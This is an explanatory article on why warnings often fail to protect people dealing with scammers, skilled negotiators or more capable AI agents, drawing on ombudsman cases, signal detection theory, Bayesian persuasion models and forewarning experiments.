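# Why forewarning fails to protect people dealing with more capable counterparties

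## What is a forewarning, and what must it do to protect someone?

Forewarning means telling people, before or during a dealing, that the other side intends to influence them or has an advantage over them. Banks, governments and technology companies rely on it heavily because warnings cost little and leave the decision to the recipient. Psychologists, economists and disaster planners have found that some warnings prevent most of the mistakes they target, while others make no measurable difference.

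The Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between British banks and their customers, ruled in *DRN-5892698* on the case of a man over 80, identified as Mr A. In July 2024, a caller claiming to be investigating fraud inside the Co-operative Bank persuaded him to make two payments to a stranger's account, supposedly to trap the culprit. The bank held both payments and spoke to Mr A four times. On every call, staff asked whether anyone had coached him or told him to lie, and gave the example of someone posing as the police or the bank, which was almost exactly what was happening. With the scammer on the line telling him what to answer, Mr A said he was paying his builder, and he sent £12,013.

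The counterparty is the person, firm or AI system on the other side of a conversation, contract or bargain. For Mr A that was the scammer, not the bank. A disclosure states a fact about the counterparty or the deal, such as a fee, a conflict of interest or the use of AI. It can fall short of a forewarning. An adviser who mentions earning a commission on a fund has made a disclosure, but the client still has to work out that the commission may have shaped the advice. A static warning, such as a label or banner, has the same wording whatever the counterparty does. A live alert responds to a particular move by the counterparty and describes it while the dealing is still under way. The bank's question to Mr A had features of both, since his payment triggered it but staff used the same words in all four calls.

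The capability gap is the counterparty's advantage in knowledge, skill, practice, time or control over the terms. These advantages often occur together, but they are distinct. A used-car dealer who knows the gearbox is worn has an advantage in knowledge. The two sides differed in skill in *Project Deal*, a marketplace run by the AI company Anthropic in which AI agents (AI systems that take actions for someone, such as bargaining or buying) traded goods for its employees. The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* reports that 69 employees took part for a week in December 2025, that the stronger models negotiated better prices, and that the people with weaker agents did not realize they were losing out. Galanter's *Why the "haves" come out ahead*, an essay on the legal system, describes an advantage in practice by contrasting "one-shotters", who rarely go to court,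 with "repeat players", who have litigated before and expect to again. A firm with months to draft a form that its customers read in a minute has an advantage in time, and if those customers can only accept the form or walk away, the firm also controls the terms. A warning can narrow a gap in knowledge if it supplies the missing fact, but it does much less to narrow the other gaps.

### The steps a warning has to complete

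In *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, Mileti and Peek (2000) reviewed studies of floods, earthquakes, tornadoes, explosions and chemical leaks, and found that people responded in the same sequence in all of them. They hear the warning, understand it, believe it, take it to be about themselves, decide what to do, and do it. *A Communication–Human Information Processing (C–HIP) approach to warning effectiveness in the workplace* describes a similar chain, in which any stage can be a bottleneck that stops the process. For dealings with a counterparty, the chain has six steps: the person must notice the warning, believe it, see that it applies to this case, know which move is harmful, have an alternative, and act in time.

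If each of the six steps in this chain worked for 80% of people, independently of the others, only about 26% would complete all six. However, Lindell and Perry (2012) point out in *The Protective Action Decision Model* that few people follow every step in sequence, and that a source with enough credibility or power can get immediate compliance without explaining anything. Warnings about scammers face a further difficulty that disaster warnings do not, because a scammer can tell people to ignore the warning and can target whichever step is weakest.

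A warning about gift-card scams can fail because people don't notice it or because they don't believe it. Axios' *Retailers can't keep scammers away from their favorite payment form* (2024) reported that victims say they never see warning signs on the gift-card racks. People also get used to warnings and stop heeding them, and may ignore even a new warning if it resembles others, according to *A Review of Scam Prevention Messaging Research* (2024), a committee report for the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Other victims, interviewed by DeLiema, Volker and Worley for *Consumer Experiences with Gift Card Payment Scams* (2023), had read the signs in the shop but paid anyway because the scammer had coached them to ignore the signs. By then, they trusted the scammer more than the shop. A reassuring symbol can also weaken a warning. In an experiment described in the FTC report, privacy warnings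 made people disclose less about themselves, except when a privacy seal was also on display.

Someone may believe a warning and still think it is meant for others. In a survey of 2,000 adults that the same committee cites, 83% thought other people were more likely than themselves to fall for a scam. Mr A may also have thought the warning didn't apply to him. He confirmed that he understood the bank's question, but the scammer had told him he was helping with a fraud investigation, and most people don't picture a victim in that role.

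General advice to be careful does not help people with the fourth step, knowing which move is harmful. *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* reports two experiments on phishing (emails that imitate a trusted sender to get passwords or money). The participants behaved cautiously but remained vulnerable because they were poor at telling which emails were fake. Mileti and Peek note that when officials order people to "evacuate", some will go only as far as the front yard. They want every warning to cover the nature of the hazard, the place, the action to take, the time left and the source, whereas "Beware of scams" covers, at best, the nature of the hazard.

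People who issue warnings can easily forget that the person being warned needs an alternative, because they usually have one themselves. Lindell and Perry note that some people in a hurricane's path have no vehicle, no money for a hotel and no friends nearby, so emergency managers have to send buses and open public shelters. A tenant who learns that a lease is harsh has a similar problem if every landlord in town uses the same lease.

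Finally, the warning has to arrive and take effect while there is still something to save. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6190711*, a bank stepped in when Mr B tried to send £13,000. The warning made him recognise the scam, but earlier payments had already gone through. An investigator found that the bank should have acted at the fifth of them, for £3,000, on the same day. People who receive a vague warning can also run out of time because they look for more information before acting. Lindell and Perry describe cycles of searching that last until it is too late to act.

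A warning can work very well when it takes over the hardest step. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a long experiment with simulated phishing, employees who saw no warnings clicked on the dangerous links 3,964 times. A short warning on top of suspicious emails brought this down to 1,427 clicks and a detailed one to 1,289, though the difference between the two warnings was not significant. This fits the idea that noticing the suspicious email was the bottleneck, and that once a warning pointed it out, a longer explanation added little.

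### Persuasion knowledge

People who receive a warning already know something about persuasion. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) uses the term persuasion knowledge for what people know about persuaders' goals and tactics and how to cope with them. It describes how consumers build up this knowledge and use it to adjust their view of both the product and the seller. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025) traces the model's growing influence in consumer psychology and advertising research. A forewarning can be read as an attempt to add to persuasion knowledge or to bring it to mind at the right moment. The second may be harder, especially with a frightened person on the telephone, who has little mental capacity to spare. According to the teaching notes *Persuasion and attitude change*, Campbell and Kirmani found in 2000 that whether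 people infer a persuader's motives depends on how readily this knowledge comes to mind and how much spare mental capacity they have.

### Suspicion and discernment

If people catch more scams after reading a warning, they may have improved their discernment, which is the ability to tell deceptive offers or messages from honest ones. They may also simply have started to distrust everything. This general readiness to call things deceptive, whether or not they are, is called response bias. Signal detection theory, which *Cognitive load and individual differences as drivers of health-related misinformation* traces to sensory psychology, gives a way to measure discernment and response bias separately.

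Imagine that each message strikes the reader as more or less suspicious. Scams score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. The reader picks a cut-off and flags everything above it. A flagged scam is a hit, and a flagged honest message is a false alarm. Discernment is the distance between the averages of the two groups, and response bias is the position of the cut-off. The usual measure of the distance is d-prime, which *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) gives as

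$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0. The same paper measures bias with a figure called β. With scams as the thing to detect, a β above 1 means the reader is reluctant to cry scam, and a β below 1 means the reader is quick to.

Take a reader who judges 100 scams and 100 honest messages before a warning, and as many again after it.

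| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Scams flagged (hits) | 60 | 83 |
| Honest messages flagged (false alarms) | 10 | 28 |
| Correct judgements out of 200 | 150 | 155 |
| d-prime | 0.253 + 1.282 = 1.535 | 0.954 + 0.583 = 1.537 |
| β | 2.20 | 0.75 |

The warning has made the reader more suspicious but no better at telling the messages apart, since sensitivity is about 1.54 both before and after it. A researcher who looked only at cruder scores would wrongly conclude that the warning had taught the reader something, because the number of correct judgements rises by five and the difference between hits and false alarms grows from 50 to 55. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, make this objection to much research on false news.

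The even split of scams and honest messages also makes the warning look more useful than it would if scams were rarer. If only 100 messages in 10,000 were scams, the same change would catch 23 more of them and flag 1,782 more honest messages, about 77 for every extra scam caught. Whether that many false alarms is acceptable depends on the stakes. Ringing the bank to check a genuine message takes a few minutes, while a missed scam can cost someone their savings.

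People in Kenya who read tips about scams responded much like the invented reader. In *Can you spot a scam?*, Kubilay, Raiber and colleagues (2023) showed 1,000 people real scam texts and real messages from banks and phone companies. Halfway through, a randomly chosen half read common tips about spelling mistakes, unknown senders, shortened links and requests for a PIN. People without tips went on to classify 69% of the scams and 71% of the genuine messages correctly. Tips raised accuracy on scams by 8 percentage points, but lowered accuracy on genuine messages by 9 points among people who weren't paid for right answers. With these averages, the formula gives a d-prime of about 1.05 without tips and 1.04 with them. The senders were partly to blame, because two of the four genuine messages had features that the tips warned against. Tips did seem to help people with more education and more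 experience of digital finance.

Warnings and training can do more than breed suspicion. The best-known dispute concerns inoculation, which exposes people to a weakened form of a manipulative argument or technique, with its refutation, so that they resist the full form later. In the online game *Bad News*, players learn the tricks of false news by using them. Seabrooke and colleagues describe an earlier re-analysis by two of them, which found that in all but two cases the game made players readier to call any headline false but no better at telling true from false. They also list three newer experiments that found better discernment, though the gains were small. Their own test, with 150 Indian participants, found no significant change in discernment or in the general readiness to call headlines false, known as response bias. By contrast, *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological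 Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that games and videos improved discernment without increasing response bias. Both teams used methods that separate discernment from response bias, so the choice of measure alone cannot explain the disagreement.

### What studies measure

Studies of warnings measure success in very different ways. Some measure whether people know of the danger or feel suspicious. Others measure trust in the counterparty or belief in a particular claim. Fewer record what people choose, and fewer still record how much money they lose. A warning that changes one of these may not change the next.

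*SCRIPTMIND* (2026), a study of telephone fraud, measured only the early effects of a warning. It compared the average suspicion of 30 people who received a single warning with that of 30 who received none, across the stages of a scam script. The warned group was slightly more suspicious, but the difference was not significant, and with so few people the data fit anything from a small fall in suspicion to a substantial rise. The researchers also asked whether people intended to end the call, which is closer to a choice than suspicion is, but is still only an intention. In Kenya, Kubilay and colleagues found that tips left people more confident in their judgements and no less trusting of digital finance. They could not observe whether anyone later lost less money.

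People can believe a warning and still not act on it, because belief is only one of the things that affect their choice. Participants in *Quantifying Phishing Susceptibility for Detection and Behavior Decisions* performed differently when they had to judge an email than when they had to respond to it. Lindell and Perry cite several studies in which people's sense of risk was unrelated to the precautions they took. They argue that what people think of a precaution matters as much as what they think of the danger. Social pressure matters too. In an experiment that the FTC committee describes, a friendly researcher asked shoppers to fill in a questionnaire with a warning on every page never to share personal or bank details. The warning did not make them significantly less likely to give their account number.

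Changing what someone believes or decides doesn't always prevent a financial loss. Mr B made the right choice about the £13,000 and was still out of pocket. Mr A eventually realised what had happened and reported it, but by then most of the money had left the receiving account. Losses can also fall without anyone's beliefs changing. Axios reported that Walmart freezes a gift card that moves too quickly across the United States, whatever the buyer believes.

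## How can people lose to a side they know is more capable?

People can notice a warning, believe it, see that it applies to them, act carefully, and still lose. Chess, economic theory and simple arithmetic help explain why. Each explanation depends on assumptions, and a warning can protect people when those assumptions don't hold.

### Knowing who will win

A novice playing a chess master can be nearly certain of losing and still have no idea which move to make. Learning the master's rating helps the novice predict the result, but it doesn't help them play better. In an essay on the website Read the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, says he could predict that Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, would win a game without predicting his moves. He knew what Kasparov was aiming for and trusted his ability to get there. Similarly, a passenger whose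 friend is driving to the airport through a strange city knows where the car will end up without being able to guess the turns.

Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes how an observer becomes less sure of a counterparty's moves, but more sure of the result, as the counterparty's skill grows. The name comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who found that he could not write convincingly about a mind much greater than his own. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* explains why the moves are hard to predict. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov, would move could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. So only someone about as skilled as the counterparty could give a warning that listed its moves in advance.

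Arbital uses an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue to show that predicting moves is different from predicting who will win. RandomBlue picks its moves at random from the novice's own forecast of what Deep Blue will do. On any single turn, the novice expects the same from both opponents, yet has a much better chance of beating RandomBlue. This is because a surprising move by RandomBlue is probably a blunder, while one by Deep Blue probably means that it has found something the novice missed. Similarly, if a skilled dealer makes an oddly generous offer, a warned buyer has reason to worry but still doesn't know what is wrong with it.

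The argument fails in very simple, closed situations, where the weaker side may already know the best play. Someone who has learned the right replies at noughts and crosses will draw against any opponent, however capable. A counterparty may also be unpredictable only within the game. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do in the game, but knows that it won't knock over the board. The novice can also refuse to bet on the game, and a forecast of the result is enough to make that decision.

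Knowing the other side's destination can be useful too. Someone who wanted to intercept Yudkowsky's friend could wait at the airport and ignore the turns. Telephone scammers use many scripts, but nearly all of them need the victim to hand over money or the means of getting it. A rule against doing either at a caller's request also covers new scripts. Vingean uncertainty is a bigger problem in a long negotiation or a complicated contract, where many different moves can cause harm and the weaker side has to keep taking part.

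### The judge and the prosecutor

The novice loses partly because their ability to calculate is limited. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether a persuader could gain even from a listener who reasons perfectly and knows what the persuader wants.

In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and considers the two mistakes equally bad, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but the law requires him to report the full result honestly.

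Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. A conclusive investigation would lead her to convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that returns a "guilty" report for every guilty defendant and for three-sevenths of the innocent ones. The judge applies Bayes's rule to a "guilty" report:

$$P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{report}) = \frac{0.3 \times 1}{0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

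This is just enough for a conviction, so she convicts 60% of defendants, even though she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximise convictions. He can't raise the figure above 60%, because her estimates of the probability of guilt after seeing the reports must average to the 30% she started with, and she convicts only when her estimate is at least 50%.

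| Per 100 defendants | No investigation | Prosecutor's design | Conclusive investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convictions | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Guilty people acquitted | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Innocent people convicted | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Correct verdicts | 70 | 70 | 100 |

The judge is right 70% of the time with or without the prosecutor's investigation. Tsakas, Tsakas and Xefteris (2017), in *Resisting Persuasion*, get the same numbers for a regulator facing industry lobbyists, and observe that persuasion changes the type of mistake but not how many are made. Although the investigation puts 30 innocent people in prison, the judge is no worse off by her own standard. She is no better off either, even though the report contains real information, because the prosecutor has captured all of its value. Warning her about his motives would not help because she has already allowed for them.

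The example shows that people can be persuaded even when they know someone is trying to persuade them, but not that this harms them. A rational listener who can ignore a message can always do what they would have done without it, so on average they do no worse. A listener who does lose on average must therefore be less than rational or unable to ignore the message.

**Limited reasoning.** Some reasoning errors don't make listening harmful. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) proves that listeners who give a message too little weight, moving only part of the way from their old belief to the one the evidence supports, still do at least as well as they would with no message.

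Treating coordinated sources as independent is far more dangerous. *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect* (Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin, 2022) gives an example in which the truth is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a sender wants the listener to be at least two-thirds confident of the wrong answer. With one message, the sender can succeed a third of the time. With three, it can succeed half the time. Each of the three messages is right two-thirds of the time, and the listener knows this. But the sender arranges them so that all three are right in half of cases and exactly two are wrong in the other half. Because the listener treats the messages as independent, a two-to-one majority for the wrong answer makes the listener two-thirds confident of it. With ten messages the sender succeeds two-thirds of the time, and the success rate approaches 100% as the number of messages grows.

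Warning the listener that the sender is hostile would not correct this mistake, because the listener already judges each message correctly on its own. Explaining how the sender had coordinated the messages would correct it completely, since a two-to-one split occurs only when the majority is wrong, but the sender could switch to another pattern. Levy and colleagues call their analysis a worst case, in which the listener perceives no coordination.

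Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor cannot conceal a result. They defend this with examples such as *Brady v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favourable to the accused, and the registers in which medical researchers must enter a trial before enrolling anyone. Suppose the prosecutor secretly runs the test up to three times on each defendant and, if any result is "guilty", shows the judge only that one. If the runs are independent, about 81% of innocent defendants end up with a "guilty" report. A judge who believes he ran one test would convict 87 defendants in 100 and get only 43 verdicts right. If she learned about the extra runs, she would acquit everyone and be back to 70 correct verdicts.

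The listener's false belief about the procedure harms her, so a warning helps her more if it tells her how many tests the sender ran than if it tells her only that he may have run others. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the listener does not know how many tests the sender ran but reasons correctly about the possibilities. Under some conditions, the sender still does as well as a prosecutor who is legally required to report everything.

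People can also lose because the more capable side can punish them for refusing. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the judge can always acquit, and the prosecutor's arrival doesn't make acquitting any worse for her. Kamenica and Gentzkow explicitly rule out payments or anything else that changes the listener's payoffs, so their model doesn't cover an employer who can dismiss staff for refusing a new contract. Workers who understand every clause of that contract can still end up worse off than if the employer had never offered it.

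The judge could get more than 70% of verdicts right if she could commit to a stricter standard in advance. If she convicted only when the chance of guilt was at least 75%, the prosecutor's best investigation would return "guilty" reports for all 30 guilty defendants and just 10 innocent ones, and 90 verdicts would be right. But if she then received a report showing a 60% chance of guilt, she would want to convict. Tsakas and colleagues suggest that people in her position make it harder for themselves to back down. For example, a regulator might publicly promise to abolish a tax break, so that keeping it would damage the regulator's credibility.

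A judge who penalizes herself for convicting is not automatically better off. Suppose a correct verdict is worth one point to her and each conviction loses her half a point. She then convicts only when she is at least 75% sure of guilt, but the 40 convictions lose her 20 points, which cancels out the 20 extra correct verdicts. A random penalty can do better, as Tsakas and colleagues show. Suppose convicting will lose her a full point in six cases out of ten, and the prosecutor has to design the investigation before anyone knows which. An investigation designed to leave her 50% sure of guilt now secures convictions in only 24% of cases, whereas a conclusive one secures them in 30%, if ties still go to the prosecutor. He therefore investigates fully, and her average payoff rises from 0.70 to 0.82 even after the penalties. In this model, protection comes from a commitment that the persuader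 has to take into account, and a warning could help by prompting people to make one.

### When refusing has a price

The judge's dealings are all with the same prosecutor. Someone answering the telephone or shopping online deals mostly with honest counterparties, and refusing them means giving something up. Suppose a share q of counterparties is honest and the person can't tell which. Accepting an offer gains 20 from an honest counterparty and loses 200 to a dishonest one, and refusing gains nothing. The average gain from accepting is

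$$20q - 200(1-q) = 220q - 200$$

which is positive only if q is above 10/11, or about 0.909.

| Share believed honest | Average gain from accepting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 9.0 | Accept everyone |
| 0.92 | 2.4 | Accept everyone |
| 0.90 | −2.0 | Refuse everyone |

A warning that lowers the person's estimate of the share of honest counterparties from 0.95 to 0.92 cuts the gain they expect by almost three-quarters, but they still accept every offer. A slightly stronger warning, which lowers the estimate to 0.90, makes them refuse every offer. If 0.90 is correct, refusing 100 offers avoids losses of 2,000 to ten dishonest counterparties and gives up gains of 1,800 from ninety honest ones, a small net benefit. If the true share is 0.95, refusing those 100 offers gives up a net gain of 900. A general warning therefore tends either to leave behavior unchanged or to end useful trade.

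Honest sellers lose too. Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, describes a market in which owners know the quality of their used cars but buyers know only the average quality of the cars for sale. In one version, the cars' values to their owners are spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth 50% more to a buyer. At a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at less than 1 will sell, so the average car on offer is worth 0.75 to a buyer, which is less than the price. The same problem arises at every other price up to 2. Above 2, all the owners would sell, but the average car would be worth only 1.5 to a buyer. No cars are sold, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

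These buyers don't buy because they fully understand their disadvantage. Buyers who overlook it suffer the winner's curse, in which sellers tend to accept an offer just when the item is worth less than the buyer expected. Akerlof counts the cost of dishonesty as both what dishonest sellers take from their victims and the legitimate business they drive out.

The all-or-nothing result depends on the person having only two choices. Suppose they can also pay 12 for a check that always exposes a dishonest counterparty. Checking everyone and dealing only with the honest gains 20q − 12 on average. At q = 0.95, checking gains 7, which is still less than accepting without a check gains. At 0.92, checking gains 6.4 and accepting without a check gains 2.4, so the mild warning that previously had no effect now leads to a better decision. At 0.90, checking gains 6, so the stronger warning no longer ends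 trade. Better discernment works like a cheaper but less reliable check.

People also differ in what they stand to gain and lose, so the same warning will push some past their cut-off but not others. Averages might show a modest rise in caution even if each person had either changed nothing or stopped dealing altogether.

### Counterparties who adapt

A public warning also reaches the people it is about. If consumers are told to look for spelling mistakes, scammers can easily correct their spelling, and the warning may then make a well-written scam look safer. The scammer who told Mr A how to answer his bank's questions had adapted to the bank's warning in much the same way.

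Legitimate firms can adapt as well. *Obfuscation, Learning, and the Evolution of Investor Sophistication* (Carlin and Manso, 2011) models a company that sells several mutual funds and earns more from customers who don't know which is best. Expert investors always know. The others gradually learn, but the company can pay to change its range of funds, which forces them to start again. For instance, a company might offer two funds with different fees. As customers discover the cheaper one, it launches a third fund with low fees and gradually raises the fees on the one they discovered.

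The company gains little from these changes if investors learn very slowly, because they stay confused anyway, or if they learn very fast, because the confusion soon wears off. It makes the most changes when they learn at a moderate speed. Teaching slow learners to learn slightly faster can therefore lead the company to change its funds more often, and the money it wastes on doing so leaves society worse off. Carlin and Manso also find that competition makes the changes less profitable, as does a larger share of permanent experts when investors learn on their own. These results are theoretical. The model predicts more product changes among types of fund whose prices vary widely, but nobody had tested that when Carlin and Manso wrote.

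A counterparty that deals with someone repeatedly can adapt to that person. Pan and colleagues consider a sender, such as an AI platform, that does not know how heavily a listener discounts its messages. The sender begins with stronger evidence than it probably needs, then weakens it in small steps until the listener stops complying. It starts strong because it loses almost nothing by giving slightly too much evidence but loses the whole opportunity by giving too little. Over T rounds, its total loss compared with a sender who knew the discount from the start grows only in proportion to log log T, which increases by about a third when T goes from a thousand to a million.

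This kind of adaptation can help the listener. Suppose a warning makes the judge give the prosecutor's reports only half their proper weight. By Pan and colleagues' formula, a report now has to show a 70% probability of guilt before she will convict. A prosecutor who knows this will run an investigation that returns "guilty" reports for about 13 innocent defendants instead of 30, and the judge will get 87 verdicts right. If he doesn't know, his reports won't convince her, and she will still get only 70 right. If she gives his reports less than about 29% of their proper weight, even conclusive proof won't persuade her to convict. With more than two possible actions, the sender's knowledge of the discount can leave the listener better or worse off, and Pan and colleagues give an example of each.

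Conversations give a persuader a further advantage over people who reason badly. Earlier work established that releasing information in stages never helps a persuader against a listener who follows Bayes's rule. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Azrieli and Das, 2025) shows that it can help against listeners who update their beliefs in systematically distorted ways. Such a listener may need more protection in a long conversation than when reading a single advertisement.

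A warning is more likely to keep working after the counterparty adapts if it targets something they can't easily give up. A scammer can change the story, the accent and the supposed employer within a day, but still needs a way to collect the money.

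## Does knowing that persuasion is coming make people resist it?

Social psychologists have tested forewarnings in the laboratory since the early 1960s. In a typical experiment, college students hear a case for something they oppose, such as new exams they would have to pass to graduate. The experimenter warns some of them beforehand and later compares their opinions with those of the students who weren't warned. The warning may give the topic and the speaker's position, or only the speaker's intention to change the listener's mind.

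For decades the results seemed to contradict each other, and in 1969 the psychologist William McGuire called the effect of warnings "frustratingly elusive". *Forewarned and Forearmed?* (Wood and Quinn, 2003) explained much of the inconsistency by separating experiments that measured opinions after the warning but before the appeal from those that measured them after the appeal. The effects below are in standard deviations (d). A positive figure means that the first group's opinions were closer to the speaker's position than the second group's, and a negative figure means that they were further away.

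| Groups compared | Studies | Average effect (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Warned and unwarned people, before the appeal | 20 | +0.37 |
| Warned and unwarned people, after the appeal | 17 | −0.38 |
| People who got the warning and the appeal, and people who got neither | 7 | +0.21 |

People who were warned of an appeal moved towards its position before hearing it, but resisted it once they had heard it. In 16 of the 17 studies, the effect after the appeal was in the direction of resistance. It was large enough that the average warned person ended up further from the speaker's position than about 65% of unwarned people.

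The last row shows that the warning weakened the appeal without cancelling it. Adding the two later figures together suggests that the appeal moved unwarned people by about 0.6 and warned people by about 0.2, so the warning removed roughly two-thirds of the appeal's effect. This estimate is rough because the figures come from different sets of studies. Results also varied considerably across the seven studies in the last row. When Wood and Quinn allowed for that variation, plausible averages ranged from −0.15 to 0.61, which includes no persuasion.

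The kind of warning hardly mattered once people had heard the appeal. Warnings of intent alone produced an effect of −0.45, and warnings of topic and position alone produced −0.42. This fits poorly with reactance theory, which holds that people resist because they resent a threat to their freedom to think what they like. If resentment caused the resistance, announcing an intention to persuade should provoke the most resistance.

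The strength of the speaker's arguments made no significant difference either, so there is no sign that warned people resisted weak arguments while accepting strong ones. The experiments did not test discernment, however, because every appeal in the two syntheses' main results went against what the listeners already thought, and nobody recorded whether it deserved to be believed.

### Agreeing in advance

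Wood and Quinn favour McGuire and Millman's 1965 explanation of why someone might move towards an argument before hearing it. People who expect to be persuaded can protect their self-image by shifting their view first. If they already half agree before the speaker starts, they don't have to think of themselves as easily swayed afterwards.

The early shift was largest when people had most reason to expect to be persuaded. It averaged 0.71 in 12 studies where the speaker was an expert, and −0.04 in three where the speaker was a peer. Telling people that previous audiences had found the message persuasive produced a shift of 0.88, compared with 0.34 when the experimenter merely said it was persuasive. When the experimenter announced that the talk was cancelled, opinions mostly returned to where they had been. In two other experiments, people who knew of the appeal but did not expect to hear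 it barely changed their minds, which suggests that those who did shift were not simply deferring to an expert's opinion.

Warning people about a capability gap could backfire, because "The other side is an expert and persuades almost everyone" resembles the warning that produced the most agreement before the appeal. However, expert speakers, factual topics and supposedly powerful messages tended to appear in the same experiments, so it is hard to know which of them mattered. The speaker's expertise also made no difference to opinions measured after the appeal. The early agreement was temporary, though that may be enough if someone is asked to commit at the start of a sales call.

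Robert Cialdini and colleagues argued instead that people move to the middle of the scale to look open-minded. Wood and Quinn reject this explanation for two reasons. Warnings that named the topic but not the position had little effect (0.11), and people who expected to defend their views in public shifted less than people who expected to fill in a private questionnaire. But the first finding rests on only three studies, with a plausible range from −0.25 to 0.46, and the second compares two studies with sixteen others. The self-image account fits the evidence better than Cialdini's, but it is not firmly established.

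The evidence for a swing from early agreement to later resistance is also weaker than the table suggests, because it comes from comparing different groups of studies. Only two experiments measured opinions both before and after the message, and neither found the swing. In McGuire and Millman's experiment, warned people moved slightly towards the message beforehand (0.24) and ended up no different from unwarned people. In Hollander's 1974 experiment, warned people barely moved beforehand (0.07), and afterwards they were, if anything, closer to the speaker's position than unwarned people were (0.32). Both experiments used topics that meant little to the participants, which may be why no resistance appeared.

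Quinn and Wood (2004), in *Forewarnings of Influence Appeals*, turned these results into advice for people who design warnings, including warnings about fraud. A warning should point out the threat to the person's beliefs, prompt them to consider the specific consequences, and reach them when they are not distracted. It should not target their self-image, because stressing how gullible people are may make them more susceptible.

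### Time to prepare a reply

The later resistance seems to arise because a warning prompts people to rehearse their own side of the argument. In two of the best-known tests of this idea, Petty and Cacioppo (1977) asked warned participants to write down their thoughts between the warning and the speech. By Wood and Quinn's calculations, these participants ended up about three-quarters of a standard deviation further from the speaker's position than people who had received neither a warning nor a speech.

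Three experiments, including Petty and Cacioppo's, compared an appeal made immediately after the warning with one made two to ten minutes later. The delay increased resistance by 0.34. All three used topics that the participants cared about, such as limits on teenage driving for an audience of high school students. A delay gives people time to prepare a defence, but they also need to be motivated to prepare one.

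Warned people also need time without distractions. In three experiments that gave people an unrelated task between the warning and the appeal, the warning had no significant effect, and the average effect (0.20) was in the direction of persuasion. In three others, people filled in a questionnaire for a minute or two and then waited, so that the appeal came five to ten minutes after the warning, and the effect was 0.05. Petty and Cacioppo's experiments took place in quiet conditions, whereas Mr A was answering his bank's questions while a scammer told him what to say.

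The warning's effect depended most on how much the topic mattered to people. Six experiments varied this directly, four of them by telling students that a new university policy would take effect either soon or years later. The warning's effect was −0.92 when the topic mattered and −0.01 when it didn't. The first figure is uncertain because two of the six experiments, with only ten and twenty people in each group, reported effects beyond −2, which is extremely large for this research. Without them the average is about −0.6. One group of students who learned that a change was years away became far more receptive after a warning than without one (1.13).

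The pattern is also weaker outside those six experiments. In seven other studies on less important topics, warned people still resisted a little (−0.23). A warning works better when people care about the subject, but they can evidently resist without caring much.

### People who think the warning is for someone else

Few people will prepare a defence they don't think they need. Sagarin and colleagues (2002) studied this problem in persuasion as the "illusion of invulnerability". The FTC committee's report similarly reports that most people think others are more likely to fall for scams. Johnson and Madsen (2024), in *Inoculation hesitancy*, found the same belief about misinformation. Their participants worried about it, but thought they were less likely than the average person to come across it and better at spotting it. They expected other people to benefit more from training, and were only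 moderately likely to take it themselves.

Confidence of this kind can change which arguments people expose themselves to. *Resistance to Persuasion* (Albarracín and Karan, 2022) describes a 2004 experiment in which people could choose articles for or against their own views on abortion and euthanasia. Those who trusted their ability to defend their views were less inclined to stick to articles they agreed with, and more likely to change their minds. Changing one's mind after reading the other side's best case is fine, but the same confidence would keep a person listening to a dishonest counterparty.

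Recipients of a warning have to accept that they could be fooled, or they will assume it is meant for somebody else. But if the warning makes them feel gullible, Quinn and Wood's account suggests that they may give in early to save face. Telling them that the trick works on nearly everyone would spare their pride, but hearing that a message had succeeded with earlier audiences was associated with the largest early shift. Warning people about a specific trick and explaining how to answer it looks more promising, and inoculation is based on that idea.

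### How inoculation works

McGuire developed inoculation in the early 1960s by analogy with vaccines, which train the immune system on a weakened virus. Inoculation gives people some counterarguments, whereas a simple forewarning leaves them to think of their own.

Suppose a student who opposes the new exams is forewarned that people will soon try to change her mind. She then reads a weak version of their case, perhaps that graduates of colleges with such exams earn more, followed by the refutation that those colleges admitted stronger students. When she later hears the full case from a good speaker, she has a reply ready and some practice in using it.

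The forewarning in the first step is meant to create what researchers call threat, the recognition that one's position is open to attack. *The Role of Humor in Inoculation Theory* (2026) cites a meta-analysis that found more threat does not necessarily bring more resistance. The review suggests thinking of threat as a threshold. People need enough of it to start defending their position, but beyond that point more may add nothing. A forewarning is the usual way to reach the threshold, but reading the opposing argument can also show people that their position is vulnerable.

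In McGuire's version, people practised defending one attitude they already held, which is a serious limitation if they face new claims every week. Newer inoculations teach people to recognise persuasive techniques instead, in the hope that someone who has learned to spot a false dichotomy in one argument will spot it in others.

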